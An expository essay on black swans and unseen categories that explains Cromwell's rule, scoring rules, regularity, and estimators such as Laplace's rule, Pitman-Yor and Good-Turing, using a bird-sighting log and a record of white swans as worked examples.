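# Black swans and unseen categories: how much probability to give to what a model has never observed

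## What is a black swan, and what is an unseen category?

The expression "black swan" goes back to an old European belief that all swans are white, which matched every swan on record in Europe. In the first century, the Roman satirist Juvenal joked that a good wife was as rare as a black swan. The Conversation's *A rare bird*, a history of the idea, groups the phrase with other figures of speech for the absurd, such as pigs flying. Dutch ships later reached western Australia, where the mariner Antonie Caen probably saw black swans at sea in 1636. In 1697, Willem de Vlamingh's expedition found many of them on the river that now runs through Perth.

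Philosophers took up the bird as a warning about induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule. Australian Geographic's *Black swan* recounts that John Stuart Mill used "all swans are white" in 1843 to show how a large number of consistent observations can encourage a wrong conclusion. Karl Popper later used it to argue that a single black swan refutes the rule, while no number of white ones can prove it. Neither argument settles how likely a black swan is for someone who has seen 200 white swans and no black ones. Zero turned out to be wrong, and one half is clearly too high. Any person, formula or computer program that learns from examples has the same problem. Some kinds of outcome will be missing from the examples, and the learner still gives them a probability, which is zero if it leaves them out. An unseen category is a kind of outcome that does not occur in the data a model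 learned from.

### Taleb's definition

In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist and statistician Nassim Taleb defines a Black Swan, which he capitalizes, as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past points convincingly to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. And after it happens, people come up with explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the First World War as it looked on the eve of 1914, the market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet.

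A footnote in the prologue distinguishes Taleb's problem from the philosophers' logical problem. The logical problem concerns the possibility of an exception, such as a black bird among white ones. Taleb's concerns the role of extreme events. He claims that a small number of them explain almost everything of significance, so a forecast that omits them is worth little. The prologue argues for this claim by example, and a reader can doubt it and still accept the distinction. A new species of wading bird is an unseen category that doesn't matter outside ornithology, while a record fall in share prices may ruin a country even though falling prices are a familiar category.

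In another footnote, Taleb says that whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. The September 11, 2001 attack was a Black Swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators, and he regards the search for an "objective" Black Swan as the worst misreading of his idea. The bird itself was also unfamiliar only to some people. The Noongar people of Western Australia had a story about how the swan lost its white feathers to an eagle. Nearly a century after de Vlamingh, a French botanist noted black swans in Tasmania, apparently without knowing that other Europeans had already found them.

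Barth and Schreft (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, reserve the term "black swan" for high-impact events that nobody had conceived to be possible. They object to treating a black swan as a "tail event", a rare case at the far end of a known range, like a hundred-year storm, because anyone who calls an event rare already has a rough model of how often it happens. The distinction matters for policy because regulators can try to predict and insure against rare events, but can prepare for inconceivable ones only by making the financial system sturdier.

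That argument is sound, but the label is still hard to apply. Barth and Schreft count the COVID-19 pandemic as a black swan. They cite other writers who called it a gray swan, an event that people know is possible but that is so rare that the record holds few or no cases. They also cite Taleb, who called it a white swan because he thought such an event would occur with great certainty. Taleb's relative reading is easier to use for a statistical model, because we can list exactly which data went into the model and which outcomes it allows, while nobody can list everything that humanity had conceived of in 2019.

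### Two records and some vocabulary

Two invented records are small enough to work through by hand. In the first, an ornithologist logs 1,000 bird sightings on a coast that nobody has surveyed before. The log contains 40 species, 15 of which appear exactly once. The second lists 200 swans seen in Europe, all white.

Here, a model is anything that turns such a record into probabilities for what comes next. The record it learns from is its *training data*, such as the 1,000 log entries or the labelled photographs given to a program that names birds in photographs.

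A probability expresses how strongly someone expects an event. According to *Black Swans* (2017), the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guide to risk for the petroleum industry, a person who gives an event a probability of 10% judges it as likely as drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. The guide adds that equal probabilities can be based on very different amounts of knowledge. For example, a person may have almost no knowledge to support a probability of one half for a terrorist attack, but a great deal to support the same probability for a coin landing heads.

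A model's *outcome space* is the list of outcomes to which it can give probability. For a die, the list has six entries. A *probability distribution* divides a total of one among the entries, such as one sixth to each face of a fair die. Because the total is fixed, any probability given to unseen outcomes must be taken from those already observed.

Many of the standard formulas assume *independent draws from one source*. Drawing balls from an urn meets this condition if each ball is put back and the urn is shaken before the next draw, because the urn stays the same and no draw affects the next. Bird sightings meet it only roughly. If the ornithologist logs the same flock of gulls forty times in one afternoon, those forty entries hold much less information than forty separate encounters would. Sightings may also come from different sources, as with 200 swans in Europe and one in Australia.

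A *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the data come in, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. *Bayes' theorem* gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose there are just two hypotheses about swans, that all are white or that one in a hundred is black, and each has a prior of one half. The probability of seeing 200 white swans in a row is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.99^200, or about 0.134, under the second. Since the priors are equal, the posterior of the second hypothesis is 0.134 / (1 + 0.134), or about 12%, down from 50%.

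### Three things that "never seen before" can mean

**The event is on the list of possible outcomes, with a probability at or near zero.** *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* (Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, 2016) illustrates this with roulette. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel also has a 00. A gambler who knows both kinds, and wrongly believes he is playing on a European wheel, has thought of 00 and dismissed it. The paper puts the historical black swan in the same class, because Europeans had a phrase for the bird and regarded it as impossible.

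Until around 1960, engineers in the petroleum industry believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Experiments supported this belief, but they had used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that every hydrocarbon gas can explode in the open if the cloud is big enough. The engineers already had the concept of an open-air gas explosion, so they only had to change the probability they gave it.

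**The outcome has no place on the list.** A gambler who has never heard of American roulette gives 00 no probability, high or low. Zabell, in *Predicting the Unpredictable* (1992), calls this the problem of "unanticipated knowledge" and describes a traveller who enters new terrain expecting some familiar sights, such as black crows, and comes across a giant panda. Zabell distinguishes the panda from an event that the traveller had judged to have probability zero. The traveller had never considered pandas, though one may seem quite plausible after the fact. Bayes' theorem cannot help here, because it only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list.

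A traveller who has never heard of pandas cannot have a prior for them, but can estimate how varied the local animals are, and so how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding an entry for "species not yet seen", which gives all the unnamed species a single combined probability. This method requires the traveller to know in advance that the next thing seen will be an animal, and to be able to tell a new species from one already seen. Someone unaware of a gap in their knowledge would not think to add the entry.

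Writers disagree about whether the black swan was never imagined or was imagined and rejected. Barth and Schreft treat it as an unknown unknown, a thing people do not know that they do not know. They argue that even if somebody had imagined a swan of another colour, common wisdom still held that all swans were white. Faulkner and colleagues look at what individuals had imagined, and by that test the black swan had been imagined and rejected. For a model, this is a factual question about whether its outcome space contains "black".

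The risk researcher Terje Aven, a main contributor to the Norwegian guide, separates events unknown to everyone from events that the analyst has missed but other people know about. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) calls the second kind "unknown knowns". In the guide's example of this kind, a man named John drinks from a water container that people use every day and finds that the liquid is poisonous. A more careful risk analysis would have identified that danger, because other people knew that it could happen, but asking other people would not reveal a virus that nobody has discovered. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, points out that calling an event a black swan does not remove the need to give it a probability, because anyone who decides how much to prepare for it has in effect assigned it one.

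**A familiar quantity reaches an unprecedented size.** The outcome is a number, such as the height of a flood. We know it can exceed the highest value recorded so far, but the data contain no examples above that value. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes someone planning levees who estimates flood probabilities directly from the historical record. This method gives a probability of about zero to any flood worse than the worst on record. But that record flood was itself worse than any before it, so the same method would have missed it.

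De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Unexpected*, try to measure how surprising a new record is. They work with quantities that follow a power law, which means roughly that each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. If the largest events in the record fall short of what the law predicts and bunch together near one size, there is probably a ceiling, and the shape of the bunching gives an estimate of its height. They then score a new event by a quantity they call blackness:

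blackness = (new event − old record) / (estimated ceiling − old record)

An event is a white swan if its score is below 0, which means something larger had already happened. It is a gray swan if its score is between 0 and 1, which means it set a new record but stayed below the ceiling, and a black swan if its score is above 1.

The death tolls of air crashes had bunched in this way by early 1974, and the data suggested a maximum of about 200 per crash. On 3 March 1974, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 crashed and killed 346 people, about twice as many as the worst accident before it. This was the blackest of the ten events the researchers scored. The First World War and the September 11 attacks were also black, while the Second World War and the 1987 stock market crash were gray.

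The scores depend heavily on how much data there is. By this measure, a pandemic would have to kill more than 5 billion people to count as a black swan, mainly because history records too few pandemics to show what the maximum death toll might be.

Flight 981 also shows that an event of unprecedented size can result from a new kind of thing. In the late 1960s airlines had introduced wide-body aircraft, which carried about twice as many passengers as older models and so raised the number of people who could die in a crash. An analyst could not have detected this change from death tolls alone, but might have noticed it by tracking which aircraft airlines were buying. De Marzo and colleagues argue that data about a system's surroundings can sometimes reveal such a jump in advance, though they concede that a clear reason for the jump is hard to find in the case of the September 11 attacks.

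### The two questions

For both the bird log and the swan record, we want to predict the next observation. With the log, we want to know whether the next bird will belong to a species outside the 40. Nobody can name that species in advance, so the model needs an entry for unseen species. The log provides some evidence about how much probability to give that entry, since 40 of the 1,000 sightings were the first of their species and 15 species have been seen only once.

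For the swans, the question is whether the next one will be black. That outcome is easy to name and list, but its probability is hard to estimate from the record because all the recorded swans are the same colour. The answer may also depend on whether the 201st swan is in Europe.

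## Why should an unseen category not get probability zero?

Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of zero. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is zero whatever the evidence. Suppose a stranger owns two fair coins and one two-headed coin, picks one of the three and starts tossing it. Tim assumes the stranger picked at random, so he gives the two-headed coin a prior of one third. Susan is sure the stranger picked a fair coin, so she gives the two-headed coin a prior of zero. After three heads in a row, Tim's probability has risen to 80%, and after twenty it is above 99.999%. Susan's stays at zero however many heads come up.

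The formula also fails if the observation itself had probability zero. A naturalist in 1697 who is certain that all swans are white, and that sailors report birds correctly, gives probability zero to a report of black ones. When de Vlamingh's report arrives, P(E) is zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The naturalist could avoid this by allowing some chance that the sailors lied or misidentified the birds, but would then have to attribute every further report to lying or error, because no other explanation has any probability.

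The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name *Cromwell's rule* to the principle that priors of 0 and 1 should be kept for statements that are logically false or logically true. The name comes from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650, asking its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. If you gave it a prior of zero, an army of astronauts coming home with samples of the cheese would leave you unmoved, but a prior of one in a million is enough to let the evidence change your mind. If each independent test of a sample gives a result a thousand times more probable under the cheese hypothesis than otherwise, two tests raise the hypothesis from one in a million to about 50%, and a third raises it to 99.9%.

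The statistician Noel Cressie argues in *A few statistical principles for data science* (2021) that the best scientific minds of seventeenth-century Europe were too certain about swans. Asked for the probability of each colour a swan could have, they would have given white a probability of 1 and every other colour 0. He also warns about unintentional zeros. The probability of a pandemic followed by a severe economic crisis is the probability of the pandemic times the probability of the crisis given the pandemic. If the second factor is set to zero, the product is zero, however carefully virologists estimate the first. Cressie thinks politicians and most economists made roughly this mistake before 2020.

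### What a zero costs when somebody keeps score

Another argument against zero comes from how forecasts are scored. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and it is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best score on average only by reporting the true probability. One such rule, the *logarithmic score*, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave it a probability of 1 scores 0, one who gave it 1 in 100 scores about −4.6, and one who gave it zero scores minus infinity.

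Two forecasters predict the colors of 200 swans, all of which turn out to be white. One always gives black a probability of zero, and the other always gives it 1 in 100. Under the logarithmic score, the first finishes with a perfect total of 0, while the second loses about 0.01 per bird and finishes with −2.0. If the next swan is black, the second forecaster's total drops to −6.6, but the first's drops to minus infinity and stays there however many later predictions are correct.

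The strength of this argument depends on the choice of score. The *Brier score*, long a standard in weather forecasting, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is strictly proper too, but its penalties are finite. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of zero and 1 in 4 for an event with a true probability of 1 in 10. The zero forecast gets the better Brier score on average. It also scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Jewson considers the zero forecast a disaster in both cases, since it rules out something that does happen, and concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score.

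How heavily a forecast of zero is penalized depends on the scoring rule. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the true probability is below one half, the Brier score favors zero over any forecast more than twice the true probability. This is because the Brier score depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability, while the logarithmic score depends on their ratio. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 still does best under the Brier score by reporting it, but rounding down to zero worsens the score by only a millionth of a point on average. Serafini and colleagues chose 1 in 1,000 because it is close to the estimated probability of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. They suggest using the logarithmic score when a forecast triggers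 an alarm and overconfidence can lead to deaths, and think the Brier score may be adequate when overconfidence is less dangerous.

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the logarithmic score is the only proper score, up to rescaling, that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome, and it makes sense for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. However, *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that the score has no lower bound and reacts strongly to tiny changes in a forecast. Two forecasters who each gave probability zero to one event that happened would both score minus infinity, even if one of them was otherwise far better.

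Putting a floor under the score, so that any probability below, say, 0.001 counts as 0.001, removes the infinite penalty but rewards forecasters for reporting zeros. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that the floored score is no longer proper. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.0005 gets the same penalty if it happens, whether they report 0.0005 or zero. Reporting zero lets them add that 0.0005 to the other outcome, which improves their score whenever the event doesn't happen.

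### Regularity

Philosophers have turned Cromwell's rule into a general thesis about rational belief, called *regularity*: if something is possible, a rational person gives it a probability above zero. Its defenders include Rudolf Carnap, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Hájek's slides for a talk, *Staying Regular?*, show how much the thesis depends on what "possible" means. No rule of logic excludes "Clinton is the number 17", yet anyone can safely give it probability zero. Hájek therefore considers regularity most plausible when "possible" means a live possibility for the person concerned, such as something they are not certain is false.

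The main argument for regularity generalises the story of Tim and Susan. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, breaks it into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If A has probability zero, then "A and B" has probability zero.
2. A person who learns B replaces the probability of A with the probability of A given B.
3. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B.
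4. So a person who starts with zero for A will never come to believe A, whatever they learn.
5. For a reasonable person, some possible evidence would make any live possibility credible.
6. So a reasonable person does not give zero to a live possibility.

Easwaran rejects step 3. The division is undefined when B has probability zero, but other theories, including Karl Popper's, treat the probability of A given B as basic and define it even in that case. On those theories, a person can go from giving A probability zero to firmly believing it by learning some B that also had probability zero.

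A betting argument for regularity fares similarly. Someone who gives A probability zero should regard $0 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Selling at that price risks a dollar for no possible gain, which looks irrational. Easwaran replies that when the price exactly equals the expected value, expected value doesn't settle whether to sell, and the bare possibility of losing can break the tie against selling.

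These replies show that a zero is not always irrational. But anyone who assigns one must keep track of what is possible separately from what is probable, and decide in advance how to respond to evidence with probability zero. A naturalist with ten colours on a list can avoid this extra work by giving each colour a small positive probability.

### Lists too long for the rule

In some outcome spaces, a possible outcome has to get probability zero because no positive number is small enough. Suppose an infinitely sharp dart is thrown at a line one metre long and is equally likely to land in any stretch of a given length. The exact midpoint lies inside a one-centimetre stretch, which the dart hits with probability 1 in 100, and inside a one-millimetre stretch, which it hits with probability 1 in 1,000, and so on. The probability of hitting the midpoint is therefore smaller than every positive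 real number, so it must be zero. The same is true of every other point, yet the dart has to land on one of them. Easwaran gives a more realistic case, the exact value of a physical constant that experiments have narrowed down only to a range.

Some points on a line must get probability zero even if we don't treat all points alike. At most 100 mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1 in 100 or more, at most 1,000 can each have 1 in 1,000 or more, and so on. By working through these levels, we could assign a different whole number to every outcome with a positive probability. But mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that there aren't enough whole numbers to do this for all the points on a line. Such a set is *uncountable*, and Pruss (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, notes that real-valued probabilities must give zero to some outcome in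 any uncountable set of exclusive alternatives. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to accept that some possible events have probability zero, as impossible ones do.

Lewis and Skyrms preferred to extend the real numbers with *infinitesimals*, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Abraham Robinson gave a rigorous basis in the 1960s to the hyperreals, a larger number system that contains them. Each point on the dart's line can then have an infinitesimal probability instead of zero.

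In 2007 Timothy Williamson argued against infinitesimal probabilities with an example of two fair coins. The first is tossed once a second forever, and so is the second, starting one second later. Let p be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin faces the same kind of sequence, so its probability of always landing heads should also be p. From its second toss onward, the first coin is tossed at the same times as the second coin, so the probability that all those tosses land heads should be p again. But to always land heads, the first coin must also land heads on its first toss, which has probability 1/2, so p = p/2. The only solution is zero, even if infinitesimals are allowed. A defender of infinitesimals has to deny one of the two equalities, and some do, but they must then say that the starting time or the choice of coin affects the probability.

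Hájek calls the wider dispute an arms race in which one side adds numbers and the other adds possibilities, such as a dart thrown at a line of hyperreals. He thinks the critics, who add possibilities, can always win, because Pruss proved that some outcome gets zero whenever the outcomes sufficiently outnumber the available values. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments*, argues that such arguments are mistaken. A defender can also choose the number system to suit the outcomes, and *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) gives axioms for probabilities that include infinitesimals. Hájek objects to this tailoring because the standard axioms fix the range of values first.

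Easwaran has a different objection to the repair. He argues that a person's degrees of belief depend on the physical world, and that ordinary real numbers describe that world completely. Getting from such a description to a hyperreal degree of belief would require a function so complex that its existence cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. He concludes that nobody has hyperreal degrees of belief about ordinary matters, but admits that someone who thinks physics might need hyperreals can resist this conclusion.

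None of this is a reason to give a black swan probability zero. The objections about darts, constants and coins apply only when there are uncountably many outcomes. The tosses in Williamson's case are countable, but the possible endless sequences of heads and tails are not, and any finite run of heads has a positive probability. Every entry on a finite list of species or colours can have a positive probability, and so can every entry on an endless list that we can number, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Flood heights cause no difficulty in practice either, because "more than ten metres" can have a positive probability even though each exact height has none. One of Hájek's other objections does apply to short lists, since some philosophers hold that people deciding between two options cannot give probabilities to their own choice. But that would leave the choice with no probability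 at all, rather than a probability of zero, and the objection doesn't apply to predictions about birds.

### Are 0 and 1 probabilities at all?

The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than Lindley. In his 2008 essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, he proposes to exclude zero and one from the probabilities, much as infinity is not among the integers. He converts probabilities to odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, and takes the logarithm. This gives *log odds*, which he measures in decibels, and on this scale evidence adds up. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20, which brings the claim to −20, or about 1%. Zero is at minus infinity and one is at plus infinity, so reaching either would take infinitely strong evidence.

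The swan record fits this picture. Each white swan lowers the odds of the hypothesis that one swan in a hundred is black by about 0.04 decibels, and 200 of them lower the odds by 8.7. No finite number of white swans would lower them to minus infinity. A single black swan, however, does lower the odds of "all swans are white" to minus infinity, because that hypothesis gives the observation a probability of zero. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the observer might be mistaken or the bird dyed, so the evidence is never infinitely strong. That is plausible, but it is a claim about observers, and measuring probability in decibels doesn't establish it. A logarithmic scale for counting animals would also put zero at minus infinity, but the number of animals in a field can still be zero.

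Excluding 1 would also create a problem for the mathematics, which needs the probabilities of all the outcomes to total 1. Yudkowsky concedes that it would mean deriving some theorems again. He observes that a real die might land on its edge, and considers a symbol for "all possibilities I haven't considered", but would rather find a theory that doesn't need such a symbol. However the die lands, "the die shows six or it doesn't" remains certain. His argument is good advice about factual claims, where it agrees with Cromwell's rule, but it doesn't justify removing 0 and 1 from probability theory.

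### What "more than zero" leaves open

Cressie advises modellers to "spend" some probability on highly unusual events. Because probabilities must sum to 1, this lowers the probability of everything else. If the ornithologist reserves 1% for species not yet in the log, the forecast for a species that makes up 20% of the entries falls to 19.8%, and the forecasts for the other 39 shrink in proportion. If the coast has no other species, all these forecasts become slightly worse with no benefit.

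The reserve also can't always be split evenly among the unseen species. If there could be infinitely many of them, any equal share above zero would eventually add up to more than the total probability. At one in a billion each, for example, the first billion species would use up all of it. Shares of zero would make the whole reserve zero. The shares therefore have to shrink along the list of unseen species, and someone must choose the order of that list without any evidence from the log.

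The size of the probability also matters, since both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10^30 satisfy Cromwell's rule. Starting from 1 in 100, one piece of evidence that is a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the probability to 91%. Starting from 1 in 10^30, it takes ten independent pieces of that strength to reach even odds, and a person who needs that much evidence will in practice behave like Susan. Cressie asks for "appropriate" probabilities and suggests that a modeller who knows nothing about swan colours fall back on the share of each colour among birds in general. Some birds, such as Australia's king parrot, are mostly red, so this method gives even a red swan a probability above zero.

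## How much probability should all unseen categories get together?

The best-known early answer comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it in the eighteenth century to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has happened n times in N trials, *Laplace's rule* gives the probability that it happens next time as

(n + 1) / (N + 2)

After 200 white swans, the *rule of succession* gives a probability of 201/202 that the next swan is white and 1/202, or about 0.5%, that it is some other colour. The logician John Venn later coined this name for formulas that turn past counts into a probability for the next observation.

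Laplace's rule follows from assuming, as Thomas Bayes had before him, that every possible number of white swans is equally likely until someone looks. Among 200 swans, anywhere from 0 to 200 can be white, so the probability that all are white is 1/201. Among 201 swans, it is 1/202. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 201/202, the probability that the 201st swan is white if the first 200 were.

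### How the list of colours changes the answer

Laplace also had a version for longer lists. If the list has t colours, and one of them has turned up n times in N observations, its probability next time is

(n + 1) / (N + t)

This is equivalent to pretending that the observer had seen one swan of each colour before starting. Statisticians call these imaginary observations *pseudo-counts*. With only white and black on the list, "not white" gets 1/202. With ten colours on the list, each of the nine absent colours gets 1/210, so "not white" gets 9/210, or 4.3%. The answer to the same question about the same birds is almost nine times as large because the list splits "not white" into nine colours instead of one.

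The problem is worse for the bird log. If the ornithologist uses a field guide with 500 species, 460 of which are missing from the log, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 460/1,500, or 31%, that the next bird is one of those 460. With a list of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species, it gives 91%, even though only 40 of the first 1,000 sightings were of a new species. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, notes that rules which add a constant to every count do poorly when the list is long compared with the sample. They also give no probability to a bird that isn't on the list.

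Smaller pseudo-counts help with the first problem. If c is the pseudo-count for each colour, the rule becomes (n + c) / (N + tc). This rule follows from a *Dirichlet prior*, a probability distribution over all the possible mixes of colours in the population. At c = 1 every mix is equally likely, which gives Laplace's rule, while a smaller c favours mixes in which a few colours predominate. If we keep the total of the pseudo-counts at 1, "not white" gets 0.5/201 with two colours and 0.9/201 with ten. Adding more colours to the list still raises this probability, but it stays below 1/201, less than double the two-colour figure.

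These rules all assume *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the observations doesn't affect their joint probability. Twenty gulls and then a heron is as probable as a heron and then twenty gulls. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless sequence to be exchangeable is in effect treating it as independent draws from a source with fixed but unknown proportions. A prior over those proportions then determines every prediction. But the proof assumes a known list of possible outcomes, which the ornithologist doesn't have.

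### An urn that makes new colours

De Morgan's extra entry for "species not yet seen" adds one more pseudo-count. If the observer knows of t species before sampling, the next observation belongs to a new one with probability

1 / (N + t + 1)

Zabell shows that an urn can produce this formula. The urn starts with one black ball, the "mutator", and one ball of a different colour for each of the t species known in advance. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour, or of a completely new colour if the ball drawn was black. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, one of them black.

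An ornithologist who starts with no species in mind has t = 0. The first bird is certain to be new, the second is new with probability 1/2, and the third with probability 1/3. After 1,000 sightings, the next bird is new with probability 1/1001. De Morgan let t grow with the number of species found, which would give 1/1041. Zabell keeps t fixed, as the urn requires.

De Morgan gave no clear reason for his formula, and it's not obvious that there could be one, since nobody can have beliefs about the frequency of a species they have never heard of. In 1978 the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman avoided this problem by considering the pattern in which kinds repeat, which an observer can do without naming any species in advance. For three birds there are five patterns: all the same, all different, or two alike and one different, where the odd one may come first, second or third. Under Kingman's version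 of exchangeability, patterns with the same group sizes are equally probable. De Morgan's urn satisfies this condition. The probability that the first two birds are alike and the third is different is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, and the other two patterns with one odd bird also have probability 1/6.

Kingman proved that every assignment of this sort is a mixture of simple processes. In each process, a draw belongs either to a species with a fixed share of the population or, with any remaining probability, to a species that never appears again. In an infinite record, every observed species therefore appears either exactly once or infinitely often.

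He also took the Dirichlet prior to its limit, with ever more species on the list and an ever smaller pseudo-count for each, so that the total approached a fixed number θ. The probability of any particular named species goes to zero in this limit, but the share of the commonest species, whichever that is, does not. The outcome is the *Ewens rule*, which takes its name from the geneticist Warren Ewens, who derived the underlying distribution in 1972 for variants of a gene:

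P(new) = θ / (N + θ)

P(a species seen n times) = n / (N + θ)

Setting θ = 1 gives De Morgan's rule for the case where no species are known beforehand. Zabell concludes that De Morgan's answer is far from arbitrary. I think that is true of the rule's form. But the argument gives no reason to set θ to 1, and De Morgan's figure for the bird log depends on that choice.

### Letting past novelty count

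Under the Ewens rule, the probability of a new species depends only on the number of observations. A log of 1,000 sightings gets the same figure whether it contains one species or 900. The *Pitman-Yor rule* adds the number of species seen so far, k, and a second parameter, the discount d, which lies between 0 and 1:

P(new) = (d·k + θ) / (N + θ)

P(a species seen n times) = (n − d) / (N + θ)

In *Sufficientness postulates for Gibbs-type priors and hierarchical generalizations*, Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues list the assumptions from which Zabell derived this rule. The first two are that every pattern of repeats is possible and that more than one species will eventually appear. The others are that the probability of a new species depends only on N and k, and that the probability of a known species depends only on N and its own count. Anyone who accepts these assumptions and Kingman's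 exchangeability must use the Pitman-Yor rule or its limiting case, the Ewens rule, and can choose only the two parameters.

One change to the urn makes each discovery raise the chance of further discoveries above what it would be under the Ewens rule. The black ball starts with weight θ, and each draw of it adds d to its weight and puts in a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − d. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, treats this as a "mental" urn for someone who doesn't know what there is to find. The weight θ represents how much novelty they expect at the outset, and d represents how strongly past novelty raises that expectation.

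For the bird log, d = 0.35 and θ = 1 give (0.35 × 40 + 1) / 1001, or 15/1001. The discount contributes 14 of the 15 by subtracting 0.35 of a sighting from each of the 40 known species. This removes more than a third of the probability of a species seen once, but almost none of the probability of one seen 200 times.

The discount d also affects how quickly the number of species grows in the long run. Bacallado and colleagues report that the number grows like the logarithm of N when d is zero, and like N raised to the power d when d is positive. Each tenfold increase in N therefore adds about the same number of species when d is zero. When d is positive, a tenfold increase multiplies the number of species by about the same factor each time, which is 2.2 for d = 0.35.

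### Leaving out one bird at a time

While breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, Alan Turing found another way to estimate the missing mass, the total probability of all the species absent from the sample. His assistant I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple demonstration, but Good forgot the details and justified the method differently.

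One simple derivation uses the log to test itself. Take out one sighting and ask whether its species still appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, that bird would have been new to an observer who had only the rest of the log. This happens exactly when the species was seen once. Repeating the test for each of the 1,000 sightings produces 15 surprises, so the estimate is

P(new) = (number of species seen exactly once) / N = 15/1000

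This is the *Good-Turing estimate*. It needs no list of species and no prior, only independent draws from one source. The test measures the total probability of species missing from a log of 999 sightings, and Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, recall that the estimate is exactly right on average for a sample of that size. For the full 1,000 sightings, it is too high on average by less than 0.04 percentage points.

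Turing noticed that it matters how many species were seen once, how many twice, and so on. Rules such as Laplace's ignore this, because they use only a species' own count and the total. Zabell gives the example of a die that favours one unknown face, while the other five are equally likely. Suppose a one comes up 20 times in 100 throws. If every other face came up 16 times, one is probably the favoured face, and the estimated probability of throwing a one is about 0.2. If a two came up 40 times, two is probably the favoured face, and the best estimate for a one is the average frequency of the other five faces, which is 0.12.

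The same reasoning gives probabilities for species already in the log. Suppose five species appeared exactly twice. Leaving out any one of their ten sightings would leave its species with only one, so all the species seen once should together get 10/1000. Split evenly among the 15 species seen once, that is 0.67 in 1,000 each, close to the Pitman-Yor figure of 0.65 in 1,001. The method fails for common species. If one species appeared 70 times and none appeared 71 times, the formula gives that species a probability of zero. Good smoothed the counts to avoid this, and language researchers often use the estimate only for rare words.

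Flocks are a more serious problem because they violate the assumption that sightings are independent. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, suggests treating days, rather than individual animals, as the independent units. Suppose the log covers 50 days and 18 species appeared on only one of them. If we leave out one day at a time, the omitted day has on average 18/50, or 0.36, species not seen on the other days, so we predict 0.36 new species on the next day. This method still fails in Eriksson's extreme case, where all the animals live in one cave and an expedition finds either all of them or none.

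### Why De Morgan's figure is fifteen times smaller

The rules give these probabilities that the next observation will be of a new kind:

| Rule | Bird log | 200 white swans |
|---|---|---|
| De Morgan, nothing known beforehand | 1/1001 (0.1%) | 1/201 (0.5%) |
| Good-Turing | 15/1000 (1.5%) | 0/200 (0%) |
| Pitman-Yor, d = 0.35 and θ = 1 | 15/1001 (1.5%) | 1.35/201 (0.7%) |

De Morgan's rule gives a low figure for the birds because it builds in a strong assumption about how many species there will be. Under the rule, the expected number in the first 1,000 sightings is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. The log has 40. The probability of so many under De Morgan's urn is less than one in 10^15, so the log is overwhelming evidence against using the rule for these birds.

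A larger θ solves only part of the problem. At θ = 8.2, the Ewens rule does predict about 40 species, but only 8 of them seen once, and it gives a 0.8% probability that the next observation is a new species. Raising θ to 15 gives the right number of species seen once, but predicts a total of 64 species. The log has more rare species, relative to its total, than the Ewens rule predicts. The discount d allows for this. With d = 0.35 and θ = 1, the Pitman-Yor rule predicts about 33 species, 13 of them seen once, before any data come in.

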